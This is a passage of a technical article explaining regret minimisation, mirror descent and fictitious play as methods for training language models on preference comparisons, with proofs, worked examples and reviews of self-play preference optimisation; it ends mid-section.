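# Regret minimisation, mirror descent and fictitious play as methods for training language models

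## What are regret, mirror descent and fictitious play, and where do they meet language models?

Regret minimisation, mirror descent and fictitious play come from online learning and game theory, which study repeated decisions made while conditions change or an opponent responds. An online learner repeatedly makes a choice, observes the loss, and adjusts. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. Mirror descent is a rule for adjusting that improves the current objective while penalising large changes. Fictitious play is an older rule for games, in which a player chooses the best response to the opponent's average past behaviour. Since 2023 researchers have used these tools to train language models, mostly in the late stage of training where the signal is a judgement that one answer is better than another.

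### The policy and the standard recipe

A language model receives a prompt x and writes a response y one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in y is π(y|x), the probability of the whole response given the prompt. Theorists mostly ignore the model's internals and work only with this distribution, which they call a policy.

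Seen this way, answering a prompt is a single choice from an enormous set of possible responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, put the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 at 128,000 tokens, so there are 128,000 to the power of 100 possible 100-token responses. Several formulas below contain a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute, and much of the engineering in this field exists to avoid having to.

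Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the better one. The label comes from a preference oracle, which may be a person, a trained preference model or another language model acting as judge. P(y ≻ y′|x) is the probability that the oracle picks response y over y′ for prompt x. The usual reason for collecting comparisons is that people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one on an absolute scale.

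The standard way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. The first assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has one score r(x,y) and the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

$$P(y \succ y'|x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A one-point lead means winning 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means winning 88%. Developers fit a reward model to the labels by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed winners most probable.

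The second step searches for a policy that earns high reward without straying far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=\sum_y\pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}$$

with an average over prompts as well. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The penalty weight τ sets how much that separation costs. (Zeng and colleagues write β for it.) The problem has an exact solution:

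$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over the whole menu. Suppose the reference policy gives a dull answer probability 0.9 and a good one 0.1, and the good one scores one point higher. With τ = 0.5 the good answer rises to about 0.45. With τ = 0.1 it rises above 0.999. Since Z(x) is out of reach, practical algorithms sample responses and push the policy towards this solution approximately.

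### Regret

The recipe above has a fixed target. Online learning drops that comfort. In each round t the learner picks x_t, then a loss function ℓ_t appears, and the learner pays ℓ_t(x_t). The losses may follow no pattern, and an adversary may pick them to do harm, so no learner can promise a small total. What a learner can promise is to do nearly as well as a benchmark. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, defines the regret against a fixed comparator u as

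$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u)$$

and "the regret", with no comparator named, usually means regret against the best u in hindsight.

Suppose a learner chooses between two options, A and B, in each of four rounds, and exactly one option has a loss of 1 in each round. One natural learner, follow-the-leader, picks the option with the smallest total loss so far, or A in a tie. Its choices are predictable, so an adversary can always place the loss on the option it is about to pick. The table also shows Hedge, a randomised learner that keeps a weight on each option and chooses in proportion to the weights. In this example, Hedge halves an option's weight whenever that option has a loss of 1.

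| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Follow-the-leader picks | Its loss | Hedge's probability of A | Its expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | | 4 | | 2.33 |

Either fixed option would have had a total loss of 2, so follow-the-leader has regret 2 and Hedge has regret 0.33. If the pattern continues, follow-the-leader's regret stays at half the number of rounds. Hazan (2019) uses the same construction in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* to show that an adversary can make any deterministic learner's regret grow at this rate.

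Tossing a fair coin every round would have given zero expected regret on these losses. But if A's loss is 1 every round and B's is always 0, coin tossing has an expected regret of 2 after four rounds, and it keeps growing. Hedge's is 1.14 after four rounds and never exceeds 1.27.

A learner is "no-regret" when Regret_T/T tends to zero or below as T grows, for every comparator and every sequence of losses. Despite the name, total regret may grow without limit, provided it grows more slowly than T. If total regret is √T, for example, it rises from 10 after 100 rounds to 100 after 10,000, while the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Because the definition covers every sequence of losses, it doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. For Hedge, the adversary choosing the losses may even know the learner's probabilities, though not the outcome of the random draw. Losses must stay within a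 bounded range, as probabilities of winning a comparison always do.

The benchmark also deserves some suspicion. If every fixed choice does badly, a no-regret learner may do badly too.

Follow-the-leader does succeed in some problems. In Orabona's opening example, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance to the number an adversary then reveals. The leader is the average of the numbers revealed so far, and guessing it keeps regret below 4 + 4 ln T. This average shifts by at most about 1/t in round t, whereas the leader in the table switches options every round. That stability explains the different results, and mirror descent is a way to impose it.

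### Mirror descent and multiplicative weights

Let g_t be the gradient of the loss at the current point x_t. Mirror descent picks the next point by

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\min_{x}\;\Big\{\langle g_t,x\rangle+\frac1\eta D_\psi(x,x_t)\Big\}$$

over the allowed set. The first term rewards moving downhill. The second charges for distance from where the learner stands, and the step size η says how cheap that distance is, so a larger η means a bolder move. The distance is a Bregman divergence, built from a convex function ψ of the user's choosing:

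$$D_\psi(x,z)=\psi(x)-\psi(z)-\langle\nabla\psi(z),x-z\rangle$$

Mirror descent becomes ordinary gradient descent (with a projection back into the allowed set) when ψ is half the squared length, and exponentiated gradient when ψ is negative entropy. *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning* (2024) describes both cases. For probability distributions, the Bregman divergence of negative entropy is the KL divergence.

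That second case is the one that matters for policies. Fix a prompt, let u_t(y) be the payoff of response y in round t (a payoff is a loss with the sign reversed), and the step becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{p}\;\Big\{\sum_y p(y)\,u_t(y)-\frac1\eta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\Big\}\quad\text{with }\sum_y p(y)=1$$

Attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero:

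$$u_t(y)-\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_t(y)}+1\Big)-\lambda=0$$

Solving for p(y) gives π_t(y)·exp(η u_t(y)) times a factor that is the same for every response. The constraint fixes that factor, so

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta u_t(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_t(y')\,e^{\eta u_t(y')}}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. It is also the multiplicative-weights update, or Hedge, which multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its payoff and then normalises. The halving in the table is the case η = ln 2. Under this update, a response with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its payoff.

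Hazan's bound for Hedge implies that, with N options, losses between 0 and 1 and equal starting weights, regret over T rounds is at most ηT + (ln N)/η. The first term comes from overreacting to losses, and the second from starting without knowing which options are good. Setting η = √(ln N / T) balances them and gives a bound of 2√(T ln N), which makes Hedge a no-regret method. The number of options enters only through its logarithm, which helps with language models, but only within limits. For the set of possible 100-token responses, ln N is about 1,176, and the bound needs about 470,000 rounds to bring average regret down to 0.1. A real run starts from a trained model instead of equal weights, and the second term shrinks if that model already gives good responses a reasonable probability.

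The exact solution of the RLHF problem has the same form, with π_ref in place of π_t and 1/τ in place of η, so standard RLHF is one multiplicative-weights step of size 1/τ from the reference policy. When the step is repeated, RLHF still penalises divergence from π_ref, which limits how far the policy can ever move, whereas mirror descent penalises divergence from the current policy. Starting from π_ref, twenty mirror descent steps of size 0.1 on a fixed reward give the same policy as the exact RLHF solution with τ = 0.5, and further steps keep concentrating probability on the highest-scoring responses. Several algorithms for language models use both penalties, so η and τ need separate symbols.

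### Preference games and fictitious play

Comparisons need an opponent: a response wins or loses against some other response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, take this literally. Two players each submit a policy, the oracle compares a response drawn from each, and each player's payoff is the probability of winning. The payoffs always add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and game theorists call such a game constant-sum. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. By the symmetry of the preference game, some policy π* forms an equilibrium with itself:

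$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This Nash policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. Its existence does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle: the second response beats the first with probability 2/3, the first beats the third with probability 2/3, and the third beats the second with probability 2/3. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A policy that always gives the same response loses two thirds of the time to a policy that always gives the response that beats it. The Nash policy avoids this by giving each response a third of the time.

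The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this ideal. It is the largest amount by which any rival's win rate against the policy can exceed one half. In the example, the gap is 1/6 for a policy that always gives the same response and zero for the even mixture. Some papers add both players' possible gains, which doubles the number.

In fictitious play, each player plays the best response every round to the average of the opponent's past play. There is no step size and no penalty for changing strategy. The best response to that average is also whatever would have done best over all the rounds so far, so fictitious play is follow-the-leader applied to a game. As the table showed, follow-the-leader can fail badly against an adversary who anticipates it, so fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm. It still converges in two-player constant-sum games when both players use it.

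### How the ideas came together

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 and published it in 1951 as an algorithm for computing the value of a game, as Berger (2003) recounts in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*. Julia Robinson published the convergence proof the same year. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's version updates beliefs in a different order from the one textbooks now describe. Also in 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage introduced what is now called regret, the difference between the best achievable utility and the utility obtained. He found the word "regret" too emotional, but it stuck. In 1957 James Hannan gave a randomised algorithm for repeated games whose average regret tends to zero.

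Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed mirror descent separately, in their work on ordinary optimisation around 1980. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), nobody made its connection with exponential weights explicit until 2006. By then, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire had published Hedge (1997) and shown how multiplicative weights solve games (1999).

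Comparisons entered this field through dueling bandits, problems in which the learner tries two options at a time and sees only which one wins. Yue and colleagues formalised these problems in 2009 and published the journal version of their paper in 2012. In 2015 Dudík and colleagues introduced the von Neumann winner to this work. It is another name for the Nash policy, and voting theorists had known it since the 1960s as the minimax winner. Munos and colleagues extended the approach to language models in a paper first released in December 2023. The paper presents two algorithms, Nash-MD, which is based on mirror descent, and Nash-EMA, which is modelled on fictitious play.

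### Three uses in language-model training

Most of the work since then uses a no-regret algorithm to solve the preference game. The learner is the policy, a round is one iteration of training, and the payoff of a response is its probability of beating the current policy. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from this update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\propto\pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t|x)\big)$$

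This is self-play, because each policy trains against its predecessor. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single such learner is enough to reach an approximate Nash policy if its regret is low. Their theorem applies to the average iterate, which is the mixture of all the policies produced during training. It does not cover the last iterate, the single policy left when training stops, which is what a developer would normally deploy.

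Mirror descent can also maximise an ordinary reward without an opponent. The payoff function is then the same every round, so the problem does not require a guarantee against adversarial payoffs. A regret bound is still useful because it limits how far the average reward during training can fall below the best achievable. Mirror descent is mainly useful here for controlling how much each update changes the policy.

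Finally, regret can be the training objective itself. The language model acts as the online learner, reading the history of a repeated decision problem in its prompt and picking the next option, and training adjusts its parameters to lower the regret of the whole sequence of picks. Ordinary gradient descent can do this without an equilibrium or a mirror-descent step. However, the trained model has only been shown to have low regret on the problems sampled in training, whereas a no-regret algorithm has a proof that covers every sequence of losses.

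## Why does low regret in self-play lead to a policy that no rival beats?

A policy that plays against a copy of itself wins exactly half of its comparisons. If some rival would have won more than half against the policies a learner has used so far, the learner would have done better by playing that rival's policy from the start, and the difference is regret. So if regret is low, no rival beats the average of those past policies by much. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and assumes almost nothing about the preferences, except that the oracle's answer doesn't depend on the order of the two responses.

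### The preference game and a cycle of three answers

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. In the preference game, the payoff of a policy π against a rival π′ is

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y}\sum_{y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y\succ y')$$

The payoff is linear in each policy, so the win rate against a 50/50 mixture of two opponents is the average of the win rates against each. It is also antisymmetric, i.e. P(π ≻ π′) = 1 − P(π′ ≻ π), so both players face the same game.

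The cycle that Munos and colleagues describe involves three equal groups of people. The first group prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs and picks at random. Between y₂ and y₁, the first group always picks y₂ and the other two groups split evenly, so y₂ wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The other pairs work the same way. Each entry below is the probability that the response on the left wins.

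| | against y₁ | against y₂ | against y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| y₂ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| y₃ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A population's preferences can be intransitive even if every member's are transitive, as *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) points out. For example, three equal groups with the complete rankings y₂ > y₁ > y₃, y₁ > y₃ > y₂ and y₃ > y₂ > y₁ give exactly the numbers in this table.

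No set of scores fits the table, because it would need r(y₂) > r(y₁), r(y₁) > r(y₃) and r(y₃) > r(y₂), which together imply r(y₂) > r(y₂). If a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model anyway, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts that each response wins any comparison with 50% probability. RLHF with that reward returns the reference policy unchanged.

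The game still has a solution. For a policy with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the table gives these win rates for each possible rival response:

$$P(y_1\succ p)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{p_3-p_2}{6},\quad P(y_2\succ p)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{p_1-p_3}{6},\quad P(y_3\succ p)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{p_2-p_1}{6}$$

The three fractions sum to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and the corresponding response beats p. They are all zero only when the three probabilities are equal, so the uniform policy is the only Nash policy.

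Dudík and colleagues show that every such game with finitely many responses has a Nash policy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best win rates that the two players can guarantee themselves add up to 1. The game is the same for both players, so these rates are equal, and each player has a policy that wins at least half the time whatever the other does. If a single response beats all the others, the only Nash policy is to always give that response, because any policy that sometimes gives a different one loses to the policy that never does.

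### From regret to equilibrium

Let p_t and q_t be the two players' policies in round t, and let p̄ and q̄ be their averages over T rounds. Suppose each player's average regret is at most r. In terms of win rates, that means

$$\max_p\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(p\succ q_t)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(p_t\succ q_t)+r$$

$$\max_q\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(q\succ p_t)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(q_t\succ p_t)+r$$

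By linearity, the average win rate of p against q₁, …, q_T is its win rate against the mixture q̄. The left-hand sides are therefore the best possible win rates against q̄ and against p̄. Now add the two inequalities. The two players' payoffs add up to 1 in every round, so

$$\max_pP(p\succ\bar q)+\max_qP(q\succ\bar p)\le 1+2r$$

Finally, we subtract P(p̄ ≻ q̄) + P(q̄ ≻ p̄), which equals 1, from both sides. The left side is then the most the first player could gain by switching from p̄, plus the most the second player could gain by switching from q̄. These gains sum to at most 2r, and neither is negative, since a player can always keep its current policy. Each gain is therefore at most 2r, so (p̄, q̄) is an equilibrium up to 2r.

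*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives the same argument with the two players' regrets added together. The argument doesn't depend on how the players choose their policies, so they could use different algorithms as long as both have low regret.

The argument also doesn't need strict linearity. Orabona proves the corresponding bound for payoffs that are concave in a player's own choice and convex in the opponent's. This covers the preference game with a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy, even though the penalty makes the payoff nonlinear.

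Freund and Schapire (1996) used a similar proof in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. Only one player learns, by multiplicative weights, while the opponent sees each policy and plays the best response to it. The learner's regret still stays low, and the minimax theorem follows from this. With N options, their bound on average regret after T rounds is √(2 ln N / T) + (ln N)/T. For the three-answer cycle and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.015.

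### One learner is enough

The obvious way to use this result is to train two policies against each other. Dudík and colleagues do this with two copies of a bandit algorithm called Exp4.P, following a suggestion by Ailon and colleagues (2014), who called it sparring. This is unattractive for large neural networks because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, adversarial training is unstable and a second model takes up memory. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), avoids both problems by training a single learner. Wu and colleagues later gave a different language-model method almost the same name.

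We can prove by induction that one learner is enough. Suppose both players start from the same policy and use the same no-regret algorithm, with the same random numbers if it needs any. Assume their policies have matched in every round up to t, so p_t = q_t. The first player's payoff for a response y is P(y ≻ q_t). The second player's is 1 − P(p_t ≻ y), which by antisymmetry equals P(y ≻ p_t). Since p_t = q_t, these payoffs are equal for every y. Both copies of the algorithm have therefore received the same payoffs in every round, so they produce the same policy for round t + 1. The second player always duplicates the first, so we can remove it without affecting the first player's policies.

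The argument requires antisymmetry. A language-model judge that favours whichever response it reads first violates this requirement, but showing it each pair in both orders and averaging the results restores antisymmetry.

With one learner the link between regret and equilibrium becomes an equation. The learner's payoff against itself is 1/2 in every round, so

$$\text{average regret}=\max_p\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(p\succ p_t)-\frac12=\max_pP(p\succ\bar p)-\frac12$$

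The right-hand side is the duality gap of the average policy. An average regret of 0.015 therefore means that the best rival wins 51.5% of the time against it. Swamy and colleagues state their theorem as a gap of 2Reg(T)/T, where Reg(T) is total regret. The factor of 2 appears because they add both players' possible gains. They also measure payoffs as 2P − 1, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. This scale doubles the gap again, so their numbers are four times the win-rate gaps used here.

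Two short sequences on the three-answer cycle illustrate the equation. Suppose a learner gives y₁ in every round. It wins half the time against itself, but y₂ would have won two thirds of the time, so the learner's average regret and the gap of its average policy are both 1/6. Now suppose it gives y₁, then y₂, then y₃, and repeats. Over each three rounds, every fixed response would have collected 1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 3/2 wins in expectation, the same as the learner. Regret is therefore zero, and the average policy is uniform, which no response beats. The proof does not require the individual policies to converge, and here each one still loses to some response two times out of three.

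Here the average policy picks one of the T past policies at random and uses it to generate the whole response. Averaging the parameters of the T networks generally gives a different policy, which the proof doesn't cover.

### A reward that changes with the policy

Swamy and colleagues also read their result in the language of reinforcement learning. In round t, give each response the reward

$$r_t(y)=P(y\succ\pi_t)$$

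which is its win rate against the current policy. (They use 2P − 1, which is equivalent to doubling the step size.) The learner takes a small step towards higher reward, and the reward changes because the policy has changed. On the three-answer cycle it behaves like this:

| Current policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Reward of y₁ | Reward of y₂ | Reward of y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
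| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| one third each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A learner that kept the first row as its reward would move all its probability to y₂ and then lose to y₃. When the reward changes with the policy, y₂ loses its advantage as it becomes more common. At the Nash policy every response earns the same reward, so moving probability from one response to another can't increase the expected reward.

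In practice, SPO estimates the win rate from samples. The learner produces one attempt at a task, the oracle compares it with a queue of recent attempts, and the share of wins becomes the reward for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the task has many steps, SPO splits the reward equally among them. A shared queue won't work for a language model, because responses to different prompts aren't comparable. The version for prompts instead samples at least two responses to each prompt and scores every response against the others. The practical algorithm also returns the policy that did best on validation data, whereas the theorem applies to the average policy.

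Could ordinary RLHF find the same policy? Swamy and colleagues prove that in general it does not, using three responses a, b and c. Response a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The only Nash policy gives a and b probability 5/12 each and c probability 1/6. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks b first, c second and a last. Starting from a uniform reference policy, RLHF then makes c more probable than a at every positive penalty weight, whereas the Nash policy makes c less probable. (The published proof simplifies by giving a and c equal rewards, which rules out the Nash policy just as well.)

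The theorem also applies to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. In this example the uniform policy has a lower DPO loss than the Nash policy, so minimising the loss never selects the Nash policy.

These results apply to a reward that is fitted once. If a developer refits the reward model often enough on the current policy's responses, the reward starts to change much as it does in the table. Swamy and colleagues suggest that RLHF run this way may find the Nash policy on average.

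### How fast the gap shrinks

For a single choice among N responses, Hedge's regret bound applies to SPO with Hedge, so the gap of the average policy after T rounds is at most 2√(ln N / T). Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. For a task of H steps with |A| possible actions at each, Swamy and colleagues run a separate Hedge update after every possible history, and the bound becomes 2H√(ln |A| / T).

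This rate holds for any preferences, including cycles. Suppose instead that one response beats every other by a margin greater than Δ, and that no other pair of responses has a margin above Δ. The margin is 2P − 1, so Δ = 1/3 corresponds to winning two thirds of the time. Then the gap shrinks at a rate of order N/(ΔT), up to a logarithm. The winning response starts with probability 1/N and never falls below it, so every other response earns at least Δ/(2N) less than the winner in every round. Under Hedge, this makes the probabilities of the other responses decline exponentially. After roughly (N/Δ) ln T rounds they have almost no probability, and regret nearly stops growing.

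The fast bound has a factor of N where the slower bound has only √(ln N). With 1,000 responses and Δ = 1/3, the constants in the paper make the fast bound smaller only after more than 20 million rounds. For the set of all possible 100-token responses, the fast bound is too large to be useful. The two bounds also need different step sizes. The slow one uses an η that shrinks like 1/√T, while the proof of the fast one sets η = 1, at which the general regret bound no longer guarantees a vanishing gap. To choose η, a developer would have to know in advance whether a clear winner exists.

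A rate of 1/T is possible even without a clear winner. Hedge's standard bound allows for arbitrary payoffs, but in self-play the payoffs come from a policy that changes a little at a time, so recent payoffs are a good forecast of the next ones. Optimistic Hedge counts the latest payoffs twice, using the extra copy as a forecast, and removes that copy one round later. Ha (2026) proves in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that, when every player uses this rule with a small enough constant step size, total regret stays below a constant however long they play. The gap of the average policy then falls like 1/T, even when the options beat each other in a cycle. The constant depends on the number of options in a way the proof doesn't quantify, and the learner must observe the expected payoff of every option in every round. Both are serious limitations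 for a language model, because its set of possible responses is enormous.

### SPO's experiments on control tasks

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on a three-option choice problem and simulated robots, with programmed rules supplying the preferences. They did not train a language model, and they left the setting with prompts to future work. Their baseline fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to comparisons of the agent's own behaviour and kept updating it during training. Both methods used the same reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the main difference was the source of the reward.

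The three-option test directly checks the theorem. A population is split into three groups, each with a preference about only one pair of options. Equal groups reproduce the three-answer cycle, up to relabelling. With unequal groups, the Nash policy gives each option a probability equal to the share of the population that has no preference involving it. Over 50 million steps, SPO's average choices came very close to this policy across a range of group sizes. The reward-model baseline ended with a policy that picks the same option every time. The paper is inconsistent about how often this happened, with "always" in a figure caption and "typically" in the main text.

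The baseline refitted its reward model every 16 policy updates, and its failure partly reflects that choice. Less frequent refitting made it collapse early onto an arbitrary option. More frequent refitting, which in theory should have brought it closer to SPO, made training unstable. Swamy and colleagues also gave the baseline a bonus for randomness 100 times larger than SPO's, and it still collapsed. The test supports the claim that SPO finds the Nash policy in a small game, but it doesn't show that every reward-based method must fail there.

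A second cyclic test used a simulated four-legged robot on a plane. The rule mostly favoured ending an episode in the 45-degree slice just ahead of where the opponent ended, with a smaller weight on distance from the centre. Nobody can compute the exact Nash policy for this task, but by symmetry it should spread evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's end position repeatedly circled the centre at a radius of 10. On average this matches the expected policy, but the learner kept changing its policy throughout.

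On ordinary control tasks, where the preferred attempt was the one with the higher true reward, SPO matched or beat the baseline on the tasks shown in the main text. These tasks should have favoured a reward model, because there was a true reward to learn. SPO also did better when the preferred attempt was the one that earned the most reward while staying under a cap on the amount earned in the last quarter of an episode. That comparison favours SPO somewhat, since the baseline's reward model scored each step without information about earlier steps and so could not represent the cap.

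The results were weaker with noisy labels. Swamy and colleagues flipped the oracle's answers at random with various probabilities to imitate disagreement among human raters. SPO did about as well as the baseline in some environments and noticeably worse in others, which fits poorly with the paper's general claim of robustness to noisy preferences. They attribute this to the fact that a reward model averages out errors across the many comparisons it learns from, whereas SPO passes each noisy win rate straight to the learner. They suggest that fitting a preference model, which predicts the winner of a pair without assuming scores, might bring SPO level with the baseline, but they didn't test it.

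## Can a model be trained against the average of its past versions?

A model can be trained this way using fictitious play, in which each new policy is the best response to the average of all earlier ones. In a small game, that average provably approaches a Nash policy. Convergence can be extremely slow, though, and for a language model the method requires keeping and sampling from every old checkpoint. Developers have therefore tried less demanding approximations, but none has the original guarantee.

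### Fictitious play on the three-answer cycle

In self-play, the rule is

$$\pi_{t+1}\in\arg\max_\pi P(\pi\succ\bar\pi_t),\qquad \bar\pi_t=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\pi_s$$

Win rates are linear in the policy, so some single response is always a best choice, and the player gives it. Suppose play on the three-answer cycle starts with y₁, and the player keeps its current response when there is a tie.

| Rounds | Response given | Average policy at the end (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Best rival's win rate against the average |
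|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ | 100%, 0%, 0% | 66.7% |
| 2–4 | y₂ | 25%, 75%, 0% | 58.3% |
| 5–10 | y₃ | 10%, 30%, 60% | 55.0% |
| 11–19 | y₁ | 53%, 16%, 32% | 53.5% |
| 20–31 | y₂ | 32%, 48%, 19% | 52.7% |
| 32–46 | y₃ | 22%, 33%, 46% | 52.2% |

The first six runs last 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 rounds, and later runs keep getting longer. Play never settles on one action, but after 100 runs, or 14,851 rounds, the average policy chooses the three actions 34.0%, 32.7% and 33.3% of the time. The best opponent wins 50.1% of the time against this average policy.

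The run lengths can be explained by giving each response a score, equal to the number of past rounds in which it would have been the favourite minus the number in which it would have been the underdog. While the player gives y₂, the score of y₂ stays the same, because a response ties with itself, and the score of y₃ rises by one each round. The player switches once y₃ is ahead by one point, so the top score rises by one point per run. After m runs the top score is m, the number of rounds is t = 1 + 3m(m−1)/2, and the duality gap is m/(6t), or roughly 0.14/√t.

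That extra point accounts for all of the slowdown. If the player switched as soon as a challenger drew level, the top score would stay at one point, every run from the third onwards would last three rounds, and the gap would be 1/(6t). Continuous-time fictitious play has no overshoot, and Harris proved in 1998 that its gap shrinks like 1/t in every two-player zero-sum game. He believed the ordinary version would have the same rate, but it does not, as Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) recount in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*.

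### Why follow-the-leader works here

Fictitious play is follow-the-leader, so an opponent who can predict it can exploit it, even in this game. If the opponent always gives the response that beats the player's next one, it plays each of the three responses once every three rounds, and any fixed response would have won half the time. The player wins only a third of the time, so its regret grows by 1/6 every round indefinitely.

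A copy of the player doesn't do this. It reacts to the same slowly changing average, and its choices become easier to predict as the runs lengthen. In self-play, the average policy's gap equals the average regret, so total regret on the cycle grows only like 0.14√t.

Julia Robinson's 1951 convergence proof covers every two-player constant-sum game with finitely many options. It works by induction on the size of the game and gives a very slow rate. For a preference game with N responses, the bound on the gap after t rounds shrinks like t to the power −1/(2N−2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many rounds with three responses and 262,144 times as many with ten.

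### How slow it can be

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at a rate of 1/√t, the same as standard no-regret algorithms. Simulations long seemed to support this. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gave the first counterexample, a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice among n options and the rate is t^(−1/n). The result depends on an adversary breaking ties between equally good responses in whichever way delays convergence most. This left open a weaker conjecture, that the 1/√t rate holds when players follow a fixed tie-breaking rule or never face a tie. Later work confirmed that rate under fixed tie-breaking rules for some families of games, including generalised rock-paper-scissors.

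*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the weaker conjecture too, with a 10-option game in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then showed that the gap can shrink at an arbitrarily slow polynomial rate. For every whole number k ≥ 2, it constructs a game with (k+1)² − 5 options, again without ties after the first round, whose gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). Halving the gap in these games takes about 16 times as many rounds with 20 options, and about 256 times as many with 76.

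The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and adds options in layers. In each layer, play follows a long stretch of the previous game, then passes through a series of "reset" options that restore the earlier relative scores at a higher overall level. The top score therefore grows faster with every layer, and the gap, which is the top score divided by time, falls more slowly.

These games have antisymmetric payoff matrices, so after rescaling, each one is a valid preference game of the kind used to train language models, in which a policy plays against itself. Nobody has suggested that human preferences look like these matrices, but their existence means that fictitious play has no single polynomial convergence rate for all preference games. Hedge's bound of 2√(ln N / T) does hold for all of them.

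Changing the step size can help. Ordinary fictitious play moves the average a fraction 1/(t+1) of the way towards the latest best response. Markakis and Santorinaios instead choose the fraction that makes the duality gap smallest. On the three-answer cycle, the first step moves the average two thirds of the way from y₁ to y₂, where y₂ and y₃ are equally good responses. If the tie goes to y₂, no further step towards it reduces the gap, and the method is stuck. (In their own run, rounding errors happened to move it off this point.) They therefore impose a small minimum step, and prove a 1/T rate with a constant that depends on the game. The method must calculate the duality gap exactly for many candidate steps, so it can't be used when the responses are all possible texts.

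### A penalty turns it into mirror descent

Fictitious play gives the response with the highest total win rate against past policies. Suppose we subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₁:

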